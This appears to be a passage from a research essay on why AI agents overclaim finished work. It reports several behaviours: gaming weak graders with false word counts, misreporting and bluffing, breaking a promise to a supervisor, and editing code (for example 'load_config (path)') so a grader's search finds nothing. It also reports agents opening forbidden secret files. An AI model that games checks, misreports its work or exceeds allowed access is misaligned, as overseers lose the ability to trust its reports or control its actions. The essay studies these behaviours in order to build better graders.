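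In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by adding false word counts, such as marking an 11-word sentence "(12)". The judge became worse at assessing the answers as training went on, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100 percent, with the model admitting that its sentences had the wrong lengths.

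Confessions worked less well when the model had broken an instruction because it was genuinely confused, which limits their use for overlooked callers. An agent that did not recognise `lc(path)` as a call would not know it had missed one, though it could still list the searches it never ran if the form included that question. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked and reveal nothing about problems that nobody thought to ask about.

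In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) found that agents trained to report misbehaviour they had been told to commit also reported misbehaviour they had not been told to commit. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on feedback about individual claims makes work reports more accurate.

### Gaming the grader or learning the wrong goal

One of two explanations Smyth and colleagues offer for overclaiming is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Graders that can't tell a false claim of completion from a true one would reward both, so the agent would learn to make whichever claim scored well.

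The other is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported, no grader would have rewarded a false claim. But the reward would not have distinguished doing the work from announcing its completion, so the agent might have learned to value the announcement. Nobody would notice until the agent was given a long task, where doing the work takes much more effort than announcing it.

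Training records could help distinguish gaming from misgeneralization. Finding many highly rewarded runs with false claims of completion would point to gaming, while finding none would support misgeneralization. The remedy for gaming is to have graders check the claims. If the cause is misgeneralization, agents need harder training tasks, in which they sometimes fall short and are rewarded for reporting it honestly.

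Researchers without access to those records can change what a model believes about its grader. As OpenAI explains, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, train two copies of a model on invented documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader prefers. The difference in the copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows what it believes the grader prefers.

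In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a task. According to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation involved in the study, a late training version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader as training continued.

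This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make models seek reward, but the test involved a promise, not a work report. Researchers could repeat it with agents that have read only some of the files they were asked to review. If the agents disclosed the unread files only when they believed the grader rewarded disclosure, gaming the grader would be the better explanation. If they overclaimed whatever they believed about the grader, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have learned the wrong goal or just kept a habit they picked up by fooling earlier graders.

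Some false claims are simply mistakes. Bottman and Oblomkov separated mistakes from bluffing in one of their logic tasks. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier that could tell from the model's internal activity which of two answers to a problem was true. Training then taught the model to bluff, and it stopped giving the right answer. The classifier could still tell which answer was true, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the model still represented the difference internally.

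### What agents might learn instead

An agent can avoid every penalty for false claims by hedging every claim it makes. "Some callers may remain" is almost impossible to refute and gives the developer very little information. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission. When the agent described earlier claimed seven tooltips but one was missing, a good correction would have kept the other six and flagged the missing one, because withdrawing the whole claim would have hidden real progress. A grader can discourage excessive hedging by also penalising reports that describe something as unchecked when the record shows that the agent checked it.

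Agents can also make claims too narrow to be useful. "I updated the call in `main.py`" may be true and well supported but doesn't help someone who needs all 15 call sites repaired. In a training task with a known list of items, the grader could reward a scoped claim in proportion to the share of the list it covers. With a maximum reward of 0.7, a claim about one call site would receive about 0.05 and a claim about 11 would receive about 0.51. But a lower reward for honest partial work makes overclaiming more attractive. In the illustrative model, reducing the reward from 0.7 to 0.51 raises the share of false claims the grader must catch to deter overclaiming from 37.5 to about 61 percent.

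If the agent knows which search the grader will run, it can edit the code to pass that search. Suppose the grader searches for `load_config(path)` and expects no matches. The agent could write `load_config (path)`, with a space before the bracket, which avoids a match but leaves the call broken. Sending the old calls through an alias would also avoid a match. The grader can make this harder by choosing its search after the agent has finished, and by running the program to see whether any call fails because of a missing argument.

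Rewarding wide searches also risks encouraging agents to search files that are off limits. In one of Ghosh's tasks, an agent had to replace a leaked key without opening other services' secrets. Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 runs, each time by searching the whole repository for the key. When Ghosh repeated the rule at that step of the instructions and added that filtering the search results did not make the search acceptable, none of 24 runs broke it. An agent that respects such a limit can't truthfully claim to have searched every file, so the grader should accept a narrower claim if the agent names the files it excluded and explains why.
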